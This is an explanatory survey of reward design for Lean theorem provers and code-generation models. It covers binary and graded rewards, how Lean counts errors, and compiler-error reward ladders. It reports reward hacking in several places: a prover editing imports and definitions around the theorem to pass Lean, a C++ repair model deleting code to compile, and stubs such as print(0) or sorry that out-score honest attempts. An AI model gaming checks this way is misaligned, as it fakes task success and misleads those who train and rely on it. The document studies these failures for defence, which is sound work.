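# Proof-assistant error messages and repair attempts as graded rewards for provers

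## How provers are trained on a checker's verdict, and why failed proofs are graded

A proof assistant, or checker, is a program that checks mathematical proofs written in a formal language. The user states a theorem and writes its proof as code, and the program either accepts the code or prints error messages. Nearly all recent work that combines proof assistants with language models uses Lean. A prover is a language model trained to write formal proofs.

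Reinforcement learning suits provers well because the checker can mark an enormous number of attempts without a human reader. But the usual reward is 1 for an accepted proof and 0 for anything else, so a prover that never proves a given theorem learns nothing from its attempts at it. Several groups have tried to use the error messages to learn more from those failures.

### A short proof in Lean

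```lean
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p := by
  constructor
  · exact h.2
  · exact h.1
```

The first line states the theorem that, given two propositions `p` and `q` and an assumption `h` that both are true, `q ∧ p` ("q and p") is true. The lines after `by` are tactics, commands that transform or close the current goal. A goal is a statement that still needs a proof, together with the assumptions available for it. The script starts with one goal, `q ∧ p`, which the tactic `constructor` splits into two goals, `q` and `p`. The next line closes `q` with the second half of `h`, and the last line closes `p` with the first half.

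Lean's elaborator runs the tactics, keeps track of the goals, builds a formal proof from the script, and produces most of the error messages. The kernel, a much smaller piece of code, then checks the finished proof. If the last two lines are swapped, the elaborator reports a type mismatch at each, since `h.1` proves `p` where the goal is `q`. If the last line is missing, it reports an unsolved goal. Lean can continue after an error, so one attempt may produce several messages.

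The placeholder `sorry` closes any goal without proof. People use it to leave gaps for later, and so do provers that sketch a proof before filling it in. If the last line of the script above were `sorry`, Lean would report no errors, only the warning "declaration uses `sorry`". Training code therefore has to check for `sorry` separately, or a script containing nothing else would count as a success. The Kimina Lean Server, which supplies the verdicts in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026), takes the full text of a proof and returns a success status, the error messages, and whether the text uses `sorry`.

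Provers produce a complete script in two ways. A proof-step prover writes one tactic, receives the resulting goals from Lean, and writes the next, often inside a tree search that tries many continuations. A whole-proof prover writes the entire proof and then calls the checker once. *DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5* (Xin, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes whole-proof generation as simple to scale and as a way to teach the model to plan ahead. However, the model may be wrong about the goals partway through the proof, and every later tactic then rests on that mistake. Newer provers often fall between the two. The prover in *Seed-Prover 1.5* (ByteDance Seed, 2025) submits one lemma at a time and keeps those that compile.

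### From verdict to reward

In reinforcement learning terms, the prover is a policy that assigns a probability to every possible script for a given theorem. Training samples some scripts, gives each a numerical reward, and adjusts the model so that scripts with high rewards become more probable.

The most common algorithm for this is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which He, Fried and Welleck (2025), in *Rewarding the Unlikely*, call the de facto standard for language-model reasoning. The prover writes a group of $G$ attempts at the same theorem. If attempt $i$ has reward $r_i$, its advantage is

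$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Training makes an attempt with a positive advantage more probable and one with a negative advantage less probable. Every token in an attempt has the same advantage, and a clipping rule limits how far one round of updates can usefully move any probability.

If a group of four attempts earns rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 1, the mean is 0.25 and the population standard deviation is about 0.433. The success therefore has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or about 1.73, and each failure has about −0.58. (With the sample standard deviation, the success has an advantage of 1.5.) Rarer successes are reinforced more strongly, so a single successful proof among 32 attempts has an advantage of about 5.6.

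If all four attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, so every numerator is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, and in practice all four advantages are zero. He and colleagues note that the group then contributes no gradient, apart from a penalty that some versions of GRPO include to keep the model close to its starting point. Four successes have the same effect, but in that case the prover has little left to learn.

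Only comparisons within the group matter, so the numbers chosen for success and failure make no difference. Rewards of 1 and −1 produce the same advantages as 1 and 0.

### The binary reward in practice

In *Leanabell-Prover*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) use the standard method. They further trained two existing 7-billion-parameter whole-proof provers on verified proofs and examples of self-correction, then applied GRPO with 32 attempts per theorem. A proof that Lean fully validates receives one fixed reward. Any other attempt receives one fixed penalty, whether it failed because of a syntax error, a type mismatch, an unsolved goal or a timeout. Warnings are ignored if the proof passes. This is sensible for warnings about redundant steps, but such a rule needs a separate check for `sorry`, a placeholder for a missing proof that Lean also reports as a warning.

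More recent work has mostly kept to two reward values. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) calls a binary success signal on completed proofs typical of the field, and Kim and Yun (2026) start from the same observation in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*. The prover in *Seed-Prover 1.5* earns 1 for a verified proof and −1 otherwise, although it may call Lean many times before it finishes. The companion model that writes proof sketches also gets a two-valued reward, which is 1 only if a language model rates the sketch at 0.7 or higher, the sketch contains at least three lemmas and Lean accepts its structure.

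Meituan's LongCat team (2026), in *LongCat-Flash-Prover*, also rewarded the outcome and found that a plain verdict can mislead too. Around the 80th step of training, the share of accepted proofs rose sharply. The reward checked that Lean accepted the proof and that the target theorem was unchanged, but the prover had learned to cheat by editing the code around the theorem, including imports and helper definitions. Of 1,024 proofs from the cheating model, 1,003 passed Lean, but only 286 passed a stricter comparison of the code's structure. The team repaired the reward and resumed training from step 80. In the same test, fewer of the repaired model's proofs passed Lean (715), but more were valid by the stricter check (499).

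### Benchmarks and pass@k

Three collections of formal theorems recur in this literature:

- **miniF2F** holds competition problems, mostly at high-school level.
- **ProofNet** holds undergraduate mathematics.
- **PutnamBench** holds problems from the Putnam competition for North American undergraduates.

The usual measure is pass@k, the share of theorems for which at least one of k independent attempts succeeds. If a single attempt at a theorem succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of proving it within k attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$. Attempts are harder to count once a prover can call Lean while it works. In *Seed-Prover 1.5*, one attempt at "Pass@1" may include 28 tool calls, whereas the LongCat team counts tool calls against its budget of 32. Scores from different papers are therefore hard to compare unless the budgets match.

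When the PutnamBench benchmark appeared, Tsoukalas (2024), one of its makers, reported that the methods they tried had solved 1 of its 640 problems in Lean. Two years later, Mistral AI's *Leanstral 1.5* (2026) solves 587 of the present 672, and Logical Intelligence claims that its *Aleph prover* solves all 672, taking about six hours per proof on average.

Much of the research on rewards uses far weaker models. On miniF2F at pass@32, reinforcement learning raised the two Leanabell provers from 54.9 to 56.6 per cent and from 58.2 to 59.8 per cent. Xin and colleagues had gained a similar amount with their binary reward, from 48.2 to 50.0 per cent according to Zhang and colleagues. These gains, all under two points, are useful context when a paper reports that a graded reward improved results by one or two points.

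### Theorems the prover never proves

Groups in which every attempt fails are common when theorems are hard. If a prover succeeds once in a hundred attempts, about 72 per cent of its groups of 32 attempts contain no success. If it succeeds once in a thousand, the figure is 97 per cent.

He et al. trained a prover on 9,600 theorems, nearly all of which an earlier, very compute-intensive search had already solved. During one pass of ordinary GRPO training, with 32 attempts at each theorem, the prover found proofs for 7,860. Every attempt failed on the other 1,740 (18 per cent), although almost all of them had known proofs.

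Most developers deal with this by choosing which theorems to train on. Zhang and colleagues keep those that the prover proves in 2 to 16 of 32 attempts. Xin and colleagues keep about 4,500 on which their model has a moderate success rate. The LongCat team requires a pass rate above zero and below one, and the Seed team drops any theorem that its starting model cannot prove with any form of prompt. These rules all save computation, but they also remove the hardest theorems, which a better prover would need to learn from.

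Even when some attempts succeed, training on the binary reward may improve a prover less than it appears to. He et al. found that GRPO clearly improved pass@k for k up to 16, but at large k (they tested up to 512) the trained model did worse than the model it started from. It had become more reliable on theorems it could already prove, but its rare proofs were hardly more likely. They kept the reward for failures at 0 and cut the reward for a correct proof by up to a quarter if the model was already likely to produce it. Combined with a second round of updates on each batch and a stronger pull toward the starting model, this raised the number of theorems proved during training to 8,065. The standard recipe can therefore be improved without grading failures, though a theorem with no successful attempt still contributes nothing under this method.

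### Two remedies and a common difficulty

A binary reward can discard specific information about why a proof failed. Xin and colleagues show two attempts at a competition problem about the sum of the roots of a quadratic equation over the complex numbers. Both factor the equation correctly and split the proof into the right two cases. One finishes each case with `linarith`, a tactic for linear arithmetic that needs an ordered number system. The complex numbers have no suitable order, and Lean reports that it failed to find one. The other attempt uses `linear_combination` instead and passes. The two scripts are otherwise the same, but the first earns 0, the same reward that meaningless text would get.

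One remedy is to grade failed proofs. The score can depend on the number of error messages, on their kind (an unsolved goal might score higher than a syntax error), or on how far the script gets before its first error. Kim and Yun use the position of the first error, and treat the tactics before it differently from those after it.

The other remedy is to reward repair. The prover reads the checker's messages about its failed proof and tries again, and the reward depends on whether the new attempt succeeds or at least improves on the old one. If an episode has several such turns, the training method also needs a way to assign credit among them.

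Either remedy can break the tie in an all-failed group, but keeping the partial reward small does not limit its influence, at least when it enters the reward before GRPO normalises the group. Suppose four attempts fail and a graded reward gives them 0, 0, 0 and 0.1. The mean is 0.025, the standard deviation is about 0.043, and the best failure has an advantage of 1.73, the same as the complete proof had in the group with rewards 0, 0, 0 and 1.

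How an attempt gained its extra 0.1 therefore matters a lot. In the proof about complex roots, an attempt could remove the same error message by replacing one `linarith` with either the correct tactic or `sorry`. A reward that only counted errors would score both edits the same, and training would reinforce them equally.

With any graded reward, a higher score may not mean a better proof. This problem is harder to resolve than the cheating in *LongCat-Flash-Prover*, where the team could tighten its checks until any accepted script proved the right theorem, because Lean doesn't determine which of two failed scripts is closer to a proof.

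## What an error count measures

The simplest way to rank failed proofs is to count their errors. An attempt's error count is the number of messages that Lean marks as errors, which can differ a lot from the number of mistakes in the proof. Lean may stop before it reaches a mistake or suppress the message for it, and one mistake may cause several messages.

### Parse errors hide other errors

Lean processes a file one command at a time, with a fresh message log for each. A theorem and its proof are a single command. The parser first turns the text into a syntax tree. If it reaches text it cannot parse, it reports a parse error and usually skips to the next command, so the tactics in between never run.

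After a failed parse, the elaborator still processes whatever the parser managed to read. Murrills (2025) questioned this behaviour in *Panic while typing eval'd `fun`*, and the Lean developer Kyle Miller replied that it is intentional, because the editor uses the result to display information about unfinished code. But Lean's documentation says that "most elaboration errors" are suppressed in these cases unless the user turns on the `showPartialSyntaxErrors` option.

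The following attempt contains three faults:

```lean
theorem squares (x : Nat) (h : 2 < x) :
    4 < x * x ∧ 2 * x < x * x := by
  have h1 : 4 < x * x := by omega
  have h2 : 2 * x < x * x := by omega
  exact (And.intro h1 h2
```

The theorem is true. Each `have` line states an intermediate claim and proves it in its own `by` block, and the last line combines the two claims. The tactic `omega` fails on both claims because they involve the product `x * x`, and it handles only linear arithmetic on whole numbers. The last line is also missing its closing bracket.

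Lean reports one error here, for the missing bracket. If the prover adds the bracket, Lean reports two, one for each `omega`. The second script is better, but a reward that falls as the error count rises would be lower for it. Deleting the bracket would bring the count back to one and raise the reward.

### How far a failure reaches

Lean's official reference manual, in *The Tactic Language*, compares a failing tactic to an exception in ordinary programming. The failure passes upwards until enclosing code handles it. In a proof with no inner blocks, that happens at the outermost `by`, where Lean logs the error, fills the gap with a placeholder and skips the remaining tactics.

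Here is the same theorem as one flat block:

```lean
theorem squares (x : Nat) (h : 2 < x) :
    4 < x * x ∧ 2 * x < x * x := by
  constructor
  omega
  omega
```

The first `omega` fails and the second never runs, so the count is 1. The nested version contains the same two mistakes, but Lean handles a failure in each inner `by` separately. It puts a placeholder where the proof of `h1` should be and goes on to `h2`.

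Suppose the prover now replaces the failing tactics with `nlinarith`, a tactic from Lean's mathematical library that can multiply inequalities together and so prove both claims. With the bracket in place, the counts change as follows:

| State of the proof | Errors, flat | Errors, nested |
|---|---|---|
| Both claims use `omega` | 1 | 2 |
| First claim repaired | 1 | 1 |
| Both claims repaired | 0 | 0 |

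In the flat version, the first repair earns nothing. It removes one error and exposes another.

Bullets have the same effect as inner `by` blocks. If the two `omega` lines in the flat proof began with bullets, Lean would report both failures. In an ordinary script, when a bullet fails to solve its goal, Lean logs the error and closes the goal with a placeholder, so the failure does not spread beyond the bullet, even though the manual describes a bullet as solving its goal or else failing. The tactics `case` and `case'` both select a goal by name, but if the tactic inside fails, only `case` closes the goal with `sorry` and carries on, so the choice between them can change the error count. Tactics that try several alternatives turn this recovery off for the steps inside them, since otherwise a failed alternative would look like a success.

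Some errors do not end even a flat block. *Elaborating unknown identifiers* (Bailey, 2022) describes how Lean prints an error for an unknown name and puts a placeholder where the name stood. A line such as `exact missing_lemma` therefore produces an error but still closes its goal, and the next tactic runs. Two invented lemma names in a flat proof can produce two errors, while two uses of `omega` that would both fail produce only one, because the first failure ends the block.

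The number of separate blocks in a proof depends partly on style. Wang, Chess and colleagues (2026) collected about 39,500 correct proofs from several public sources for *Learning to Repair Lean Proofs from Compiler Feedback*. The proofs that human experts wrote for competition-style problems averaged 51 lines and 8.9 `have` statements, or about one every six lines. Fragments of proofs from Lean's library averaged 4 lines and 0.13 `have` statements, or about one every thirty lines. Lean can therefore recover and report another error at many more places in proofs from a prover that has learned the first style than in proofs from one that has learned the second.

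### Follow-on errors

Without suppression, one broken term could trigger a long series of error messages. Lean limits this with a synthetic `sorry`, a placeholder that the elaborator itself inserts when it fails on part of a term. According to Lean's *Utilities for creating and recognizing sorry*, the presence of these placeholders "tends to suppress further errors". For example, Lean can test whether a new error message contains one.

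Placeholders cover different amounts of code. *No local context when there is an error* (Miller, 2024) gives two small definitions that use an unknown name `b`. In `id b`, Lean replaces only `b`. In `id b 2`, it replaces the whole expression, so other errors inside it can go unreported.

If a claim is well-formed but its proof fails, later steps can still use the claim as if it were proved. In the nested example above, `h1` is such a claim. Lean reports any errors in the later steps themselves, but not their reliance on an unproved claim. Even a false `h1` adds only one error to the count, however much of the remaining proof depends on it.

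The count can also overstate the number of mistakes in a proof. If a prover misremembers the name of a lemma and uses it in five `have` steps, Lean can report five unknown identifiers, all of which disappear once the name is corrected. An error also doesn't have to appear where the mistake is. To build a set of faulty proofs, Wang and colleagues replaced one lemma in a correct proof with a similar one that did not quite fit. They note that the resulting error may appear much later in the proof.

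Error messages occasionally disappear. *Disappearing error message* (Massot, 2026) compares two versions of a tactic given an unknown variable. The first reports the error. The second runs the same code but catches any exception and immediately rethrows it, which loses the message and leaves only a `sorry` placeholder. Catching the exception returns Lean to an earlier state, which, according to Lean's documentation, also discards error messages. An error count of zero therefore does not guarantee a complete proof. It is safer to check the finished proof, and everything it uses, for remaining placeholders.

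### Unsolved goals, timeouts and warnings

If a tactic block ends with goals still open, Lean reports a single "unsolved goals" error that lists them all, so the error count is the same for one open goal as for ten. If a failing tactic cuts the block short, Lean reports that tactic's error but not an "unsolved goals" error, because it has already filled the gap with a placeholder.

The opposite case is a surplus tactic. If a script closes its last goal and then runs another tactic, Lean reports an error because no goals are left. The script then has the same error count as one with all its goals open, although deleting one line would complete the proof.

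A timeout can hide other errors. Lean's `maxHeartbeats` setting limits how much work the elaborator may do, and exceeding the limit causes a runtime error. According to Lean's documentation, runtime errors generally abort elaboration, so Lean has to handle them at the level of the whole command. One slow tactic can therefore leave a single message for the entire theorem, with all later mistakes unreported.

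Training code often sets its own time limit and cancels Lean when the limit is reached. According to the same documentation, Lean catches such interruptions but does not log them. The list of errors may then be empty, and a reward based only on the number of errors would give the attempt the maximum score. The training code therefore has to record separately whether Lean finished.

An error count includes only messages marked as errors, not warnings. Lean's *Error Explanations* lists the severity of each message it covers. Because `sorry` normally produces only a warning, an error count needs the same separate check for it as a binary reward does. Lean omits even the warning for a synthetic `sorry`, on the assumption that it has already logged an error.

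Error counts from different versions of Lean are also not strictly comparable, even for identical text. Before version 4.16.0, a one-word proof could show that two separate uses of `sorry` were equal, but the same proof now fails (Lean, 2025).

### What the number tracks

If the run completed and a separate check found no placeholders, an error count of zero means that Lean accepted the proof. A higher count is roughly the number of places where Lean logged a failure and was able to continue.

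An error count can be informative if the proof's layout stays fixed. Suppose two attempts contain the same `have` statements, both parse, and neither runs out of time. If the first has two errors and the second has one, the second has probably proved one more of the intermediate claims.

Even then, the count does not measure how much work remains. A proof may consist of nine easy claims and one that contains all the difficulty of the theorem. An attempt that fails only on the hard claim has one error, and so does an attempt that fails only on an easy one. The count also doesn't show whether the intermediate claims are true or help prove the theorem. Attempts within a group of samples normally divide up the proof differently, and this accounts for part of the difference between their counts.

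Other checkers would count similar mistakes differently. The command-line compiler of Rocq, a proof assistant formerly called Coq, stops at the first error in a file, so it never reports more than one. Isabelle can continue past a failed proof and report several failures from the same file. Dafny and Verus, which check programs rather than mathematical proofs, turn a program's specification into logical conditions and report those that an automatic solver could not prove. Their error counts depend on how many assertions the programmer wrote and how many failures the tool looks for in each function.

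### Which errors provers produce

In *Compile to Compress*, Li, Tian and Wang (2026) measured which error messages are most common in the failed proofs of two provers, Kimina-Prover-Distill-8B and Goedel-Prover-V2-32B. They masked variable names and other details so that similar messages would be grouped together. The table gives each message as a percentage of all error messages.

| Message | Kimina, miniF2F | Goedel, miniF2F | Kimina, PutnamBench | Goedel, PutnamBench |
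|---|---|---|---|---|
| `linarith` failed to find a contradiction | 22.6 | 9.4 | 8.1 | – |
| Unknown identifier | 16.3 | 7.8 | 5.6 | 8.2 |
| Unsolved goals | 13.6 | 18.9 | 11.3 | 14.8 |
| `omega` could not prove the goal | – | – | 13.5 | – |
| Tactic failed, nested error | – | – | 16.8 | 29.8 |
| Failed to synthesize | – | 11.5 | – | – |
| Tactic failed, the left-hand side … | – | 7.7 | – | – |

A dash does not mean zero. Li and colleagues list only the most frequent messages, stopping once they account for half of the total.

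The paper is inconsistent about which Kimina model these figures are for. It is Kimina-Prover-Preview-7B in the main text but Kimina-Prover-Distill-8B in the table caption. The 8B model is almost certainly the right one, because the paper uses it in its main experiments and a fuller table in the appendix lists the same figures under it.

Three messages make up just over half of Kimina's errors on miniF2F, and it takes five to reach that share on PutnamBench. Unknown identifiers fall from 16.3 per cent of errors on miniF2F to 5.6 per cent on PutnamBench, even though Kimina solved 77 per cent of miniF2F problems and only 10 of 660 PutnamBench problems, with 64 attempts at each. On the problems that Li and colleagues used to collect training data, unknown identifiers made up 40 per cent of the same model's errors. A low share of such basic errors therefore does not show that a prover is close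 to succeeding.

The percentages are shares of all error messages, so an attempt with eight errors counts eight times as much as an attempt with one. After Li and colleagues trained the Kimina model to repair its own proofs, failures of `omega` made up 40 per cent of its errors on the hardest miniF2F problems but came from only 31 problems. Failures of `linarith` were half as common but came from 48 problems.

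In the failed proofs that the Goedel model wrote for its training data, the parse error "unexpected token; expected command" made up 1.4 per cent of error messages. The proportion of attempts with a parse error may well be higher, because a parse error keeps other messages out of the total.

Li and colleagues describe Lean as a compressor that maps an enormous variety of failed proofs to a small set of messages. They consider this useful for teaching a model to repair proofs, because failures with the same message often need similar corrections. But the compression also removes distinctions that a reward could use. For example, the tactic `linarith` looks for a contradiction between the available inequalities and the negation of the goal. It prints the same message when the goal is false, when the goal is true but needs nonlinear reasoning, and when the proof lacks one simple fact.

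Errors also differ greatly in how hard they are to remove, though each adds one to the count. Li and colleagues tested the repair-trained Goedel model on miniF2F problems that the original model had not solved in 64 attempts. The repair-trained model fixed 4 per cent of the "failed to synthesize" errors, which appear when Lean cannot find a structure it needs, such as an ordering on the complex numbers. It fixed 0.07 per cent of the `linarith` failures and none of the nested errors.

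## Compiler-error rewards in code generation

By 2018, researchers were rewarding models for removing compiler errors from ordinary programs. A compiler's feedback is much like a proof assistant's. But a program that compiles can still give wrong answers, so most later work also runs unit tests, which check the program's output on fixed inputs.

### Counting errors in C programs

Gupta, Kanade and Shevade (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Programming Language Correction*, trained a small neural network, RLAssist, to correct typing mistakes in C programs that students had written for an introductory course. The network moves a cursor through the program and can insert, delete or replace symbols. Its reward uses the number of errors but not their reported positions, because C compilers often place an error in the wrong spot. The reward has four terms:

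- −0.005 for every step
- a further −0.025 for every edit
- +0.045 for an edit that fixes at least one error
- +1 when the program compiles

An edit that fixes an error therefore earns 0.015 after penalties, and three more cursor steps cancel that gain. Nearly all the reward comes from getting the whole program to compile.

With no worked examples to imitate, the network made no progress in 1.5 million episodes, because the small edit penalty discouraged it from trying more than about five edits per episode. It learned without examples once Gupta and colleagues set that penalty to zero. Their final version kept the penalty but included worked examples for a tenth of the training programs.

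The test set contained 6,975 faulty programs with 16,766 error messages. RLAssist fixed 26.6 per cent of the programs and resolved 39.7 per cent of the messages. DeepFix, an earlier tool that learned only from pairs of faulty and corrected programs, fixed 23.3 per cent and resolved 30.8 per cent. A program counted as fixed if it compiled, whether or not it did what the student intended.

Two safeguards made it hard to earn the reward by damaging the program. The environment rejected any edit that introduced more errors. The network could delete only semicolons, parentheses, braces, periods and commas, so it could not clear an error by removing the statement that caused it.

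The first safeguard can also block good edits. To change a semicolon into a comma, the network would have to delete one and insert the other, and the environment might reject the first edit because it temporarily makes the program worse. Gupta and colleagues added a few ready-made replacements to avoid this. The same safeguard would cause more trouble in Lean, where adding a missing bracket can raise the error count.

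### Error ladders for whole programs

A few years later, language models were writing entire programs. Le, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *CodeRL*, trained CodeT5, a model with 770 million parameters, to write Python programs for APPS, a collection of 10,000 programming problems with about 21 unit tests each. They used an error ladder, a fixed list of rewards by kind of failure:

| Outcome | Reward |
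|---|---|
| The program does not compile | −1 |
| It stops with a runtime error | −0.6 |
| It runs but fails a test | −0.3 |
| It passes every test | +1 |

For each problem, CodeRL also has the model write a baseline program by choosing the most probable token at every step, then subtracts that program's reward from the sampled program's reward. If the baseline fails to compile and the sample compiles but fails a test, the difference is −0.3 − (−1) = 0.7, so training makes the failed sample more probable. GRPO has the same effect when it subtracts the mean reward of a group.

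Le and colleagues also wanted to avoid penalising correct code. A single stray space can stop a Python program from running, and a uniform penalty would then fall mostly on correct tokens. They therefore trained a second model, the critic, to predict which of the four outcomes a program would have, and used its predictions to weight each token's reward.

In *Execution-based Code Generation using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Shojaee, Jain and colleagues (2023) used the same graded reward scale for PPOCoder. Where no tests were available, a program earned +1 if it compiled and −1 if it didn't. They added points for resembling a reference solution in structure and in how data moves between variables, and a KL penalty to keep the model close to its starting point.

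Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *RLTF*, kept the ladder and added two terms. One uses the type and line of the error that Python reports:

- For most errors, such as an undefined name or an index out of range, the tokens on the reported line receive a penalty of −0.3. The training code scales this up for short lines, so that the total weight matches that of a penalty on the whole program.
- A timeout or runaway recursion has no single faulty line, so the penalty applies to the whole program.
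- Indentation errors and unclosed triple quotes receive no penalty from this term, because their causes are hard to locate.

The other term depends on the share of tests that the program passes:

$$R = -0.3 + 1.3 \times \frac{\text{tests passed}}{\text{tests run}}$$

It rises smoothly from −0.3 for a program that passes nothing to 1 for one that passes everything.

### What the grading added

The ablations in these papers, which remove or change one part of a method at a time, provide surprisingly little evidence about the reward ladder. CodeRL and RLTF both omit the obvious control, a model trained in the same way with a binary reward.

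CodeRL's full method, which combines a graded reward with a baseline and a critic, solved 2.20 per cent of the APPS test problems at the first attempt. The figure was 1.62 per cent without the critic and 1.36 without the baseline, both below the 2.00 per cent the model scored before any reinforcement learning. The graded reward did not necessarily cause these drops, since further supervised training alone lowered the score to 1.50. Le and colleagues attribute the larger drop without the baseline to the heavy penalty that every failed program then receives, even one that is better than the baseline program.

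The ablation by Liu and colleagues comes closer to testing the grading, because it adds one term at a time:

| Training | Pass@1 (%) | Pass@1000 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 1.30 | 17.80 |
| With the ladder | 1.37 | 18.31 |
| With line penalties as well | 1.41 | 19.32 |
| With the share of tests passed as well | 1.45 | 19.92 |

Every addition helped, but the differences at pass@1 are tiny. The gain from 1.30 to 1.45 per cent means seven or eight more of the 5,000 test problems were solved. The gain at 1,000 attempts is more convincing, at about two percentage points. The size of the line penalty hardly mattered. Any value from −0.1 to −0.5 gave a pass@1 between 1.36 and 1.40 per cent, compared with 1.31 for a penalty of zero.

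Both projects also examined how programs failed before and after training. CodeRL's programs passed more often and had fewer compile errors but more runtime errors. When Liu and colleagues applied their method to a larger model, fewer of its programs crashed or failed to compile and more passed, but more also ran and gave wrong answers. They explain that removing a program's error may still leave faulty logic, which is harder to correct. Some of the improvement on the ladder therefore came from programs that still failed, but in a different way.

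PPOCoder shows a wider gap between compiling and being correct. Shojaee and colleagues hid the last 25 tokens of Python functions and trained CodeT5 to fill them in, with no tests available. The share of completed functions that compiled rose from 52.14 to 97.68 per cent, but the share that exactly matched the original rose only from 42.61 to 42.63 per cent. Exact match is strict, since a different completion may be just as good, but a looser similarity measure also barely rose, from 68.54 to 69.22.

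Shojaee and colleagues take the steady similarity as a good sign, since it should have fallen if the model had learned to write short, arbitrary code that always compiles. They credit the KL penalty with preventing the model from learning to do so. This is a fair reading of the completion results, but the model may also have learned to end its functions tidily without understanding them any better.

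Their translation results are more mixed. For programs translated from Python to C, the compile rate rose from 70.81 to 95.80 per cent, but a score for similarity to the reference translation fell from 56.83 to 52.15, even though the reward included structural similarity. In a separate test on translation between Java and Python, the compiler signal alone gave only a minor improvement, and scores for matching the reference added more.

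### When a stub beats an honest attempt

A ladder can make it profitable to stop trying. Suppose a model can make an honest attempt, which succeeds with probability $p$, or submit a harmless stub that is certain to reach some middle rung. The honest attempt earns $pR_{\text{pass}} + (1-p)R_{\text{fail}}$ on average. The stub earns more when

$$p < \frac{R_{\text{stub}} - R_{\text{fail}}}{R_{\text{pass}} - R_{\text{fail}}}$$

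With a binary reward, a stub earns the same as any other failure, so the threshold is zero and a stub never has the advantage. If a reward does score a stub above a genuine attempt that fails, GRPO's normalisation does not correct this, because it shifts and scales all the rewards in a group by the same amounts and so preserves their order.

Under CodeRL's reward scheme, the one-line program `print(0)` compiles, runs and normally fails its tests, for a reward of −0.3. A real attempt to solve the problem receives +1 if it passes and −1 if it does not compile. If all the model's failed attempts are of this second kind, `print(0)` has the higher expected reward on any problem that the model would solve less than 35 per cent of the time, since (−0.3 + 1)/(1 + 1) = 0.35.

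A more recent ladder is more generous to stubs. Sijwali and Saha (2026), in *SecureCodeRL*, give 0 for a syntax error, 0.2 for valid syntax, 0.4 for running without an error and 0.6 for printing any output. The remaining 0.4 depends on the share of tests passed. They had a sensible reason for the rung at 0.6. About a quarter of the failures in their benchmark printed nothing, and some of these programs had computed a value but never printed it. A binary reward treats such a program like a syntax error. But `print(0)` also earns 0.6, and if honest failures earn 0, it beats any honest attempt with less than a 60 per cent chance of success. (The full reward also includes a security score, but this does not change the threshold if both programs are equally secure.)

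The threshold depends on how honest attempts usually fail:

| Usual honest failure | Threshold, CodeRL ladder | Threshold, SecureCodeRL ladder |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax error | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Runtime error | 0.19 | 0.50 |
| Runs but prints nothing | 0 | 0.33 |
| Prints a wrong answer | 0 | 0 |

If there are several kinds of failure, $R_{\text{fail}}$ is their average reward. A model that often makes syntax errors can gain a lot from writing a stub, and this is unfortunately the kind of model that a ladder is supposed to help. A model that already writes clean programs with wrong answers gains nothing from a stub.

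Rewarding the share of tests passed can raise the stub's reward further. If a problem asks for a yes-or-no answer and half its tests expect "yes", a program that always prints "yes" gets −0.3 + 1.3 × 0.5 = 0.35 from that term in *RLTF*. A program can also avoid the reward level for runtime errors by catching every exception and continuing to run.

These thresholds, which follow from the reward formulas, show that writing a stub would raise the expected reward, but not that a model will learn to do so. CodeT5 solved only one to three per cent of APPS problems at the first attempt, far below 35 per cent, yet its success rate rose slightly under all three methods. One likely reason is that CodeRL and RLTF mixed reinforcement learning with supervised training on correct human programs, which would pull the model away from stubs. CodeRL also drew its samples from the model before reinforcement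 learning began, so stubs could not become more common in the samples from one round to the next.

The KL penalty in PPOCoder should help in a similar way, but the evidence is indirect. When Shojaee and colleagues removed the penalty from a model trained on the compiler signal alone, the compile rate was lower, whereas a model that had learned to write stubs would have had a higher one.

The *SecureCodeRL* experiment is too small to show whether its graded reward helps or harms. Sijwali and Saha tested each model on 20 problems and describe the work as a pilot. Before reinforcement learning, 45 per cent of the programs had valid syntax. One run raised this to 60 per cent, while two others lowered it to 15 and 25 per cent. Only the first run's model passed any tests, and only on one problem. No run used a binary reward for comparison. The mean rewards, 0.40 and 0.41, are too low to include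 partial credit for valid syntax, so they don't show whether the models had begun to earn rewards for printing something.

### A model that learned to delete

The clearest case of a trained model exploiting a compiler reward comes from C++ repair. For Sun, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *CCrepairBench*, a successful compilation was not enough, because a model can often achieve it by deleting the code that caused the error. They used a large language model as a judge to sort each repair into one of four categories:

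- **Genuine fix:** the repair resolves the error and preserves what the program was meant to do.
- **Trivial deletion:** the program compiles because the model deleted the offending code.
- **Excessive modification:** the model changed more than the error required.
- **Invalid fix:** the error remains, or the model introduced new ones.

The reward is gated, so a repair is rewarded for compiling only if it is a genuine fix. A genuine fix earns 0.5, or 1.0 if it also compiles, and any other repair earns nothing.

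Sun and colleagues used GRPO to train a model with 1.5 billion parameters on this reward. They then changed the judge's share of the reward and trained again:

| Model | Compiles (%) | Genuine fix (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 63.9 | 49.9 |
| Supervised training on correct repairs | 75.2 | 62.1 |
| Gated reward, judge's share 0.5 | 81.9 | 70.8 |
| Judge's share 0.9 | 81.1 | 69.4 |
| Judge's share 0.1 | 33.5 | 27.6 |
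| Judge's share 0 | 97.0 | 0.9 |

With no reward from the judge, the model's code compiled 97.0 per cent of the time but was a genuine fix 0.9 per cent of the time. Trivial deletion accounted for 96 per cent of its successful compilations. As printed, the formula would give no reward when the judge's share is zero, so Sun and colleagues presumably removed the gate for this run and rewarded compilation alone.

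The stub formula predicts this outcome. If the reward depends only on compilation, a deletion that compiles earns as much as a genuine fix, so $R_{\text{stub}}$ equals $R_{\text{pass}}$ and the threshold is 1. A deletion that reliably compiles then has a higher expected reward than any genuine attempt that might fail. Before training, the model produced a genuine fix about half the time. Training raised its compile rate but removed nearly all of that ability. RLAssist could not have raised its compile rate this way, because it could delete only punctuation.

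The model trained with a judge's share of 0.1 became worse than the untrained one on both measures. This result is harder to explain, because a genuine fix that compiled should still have earned the highest reward.

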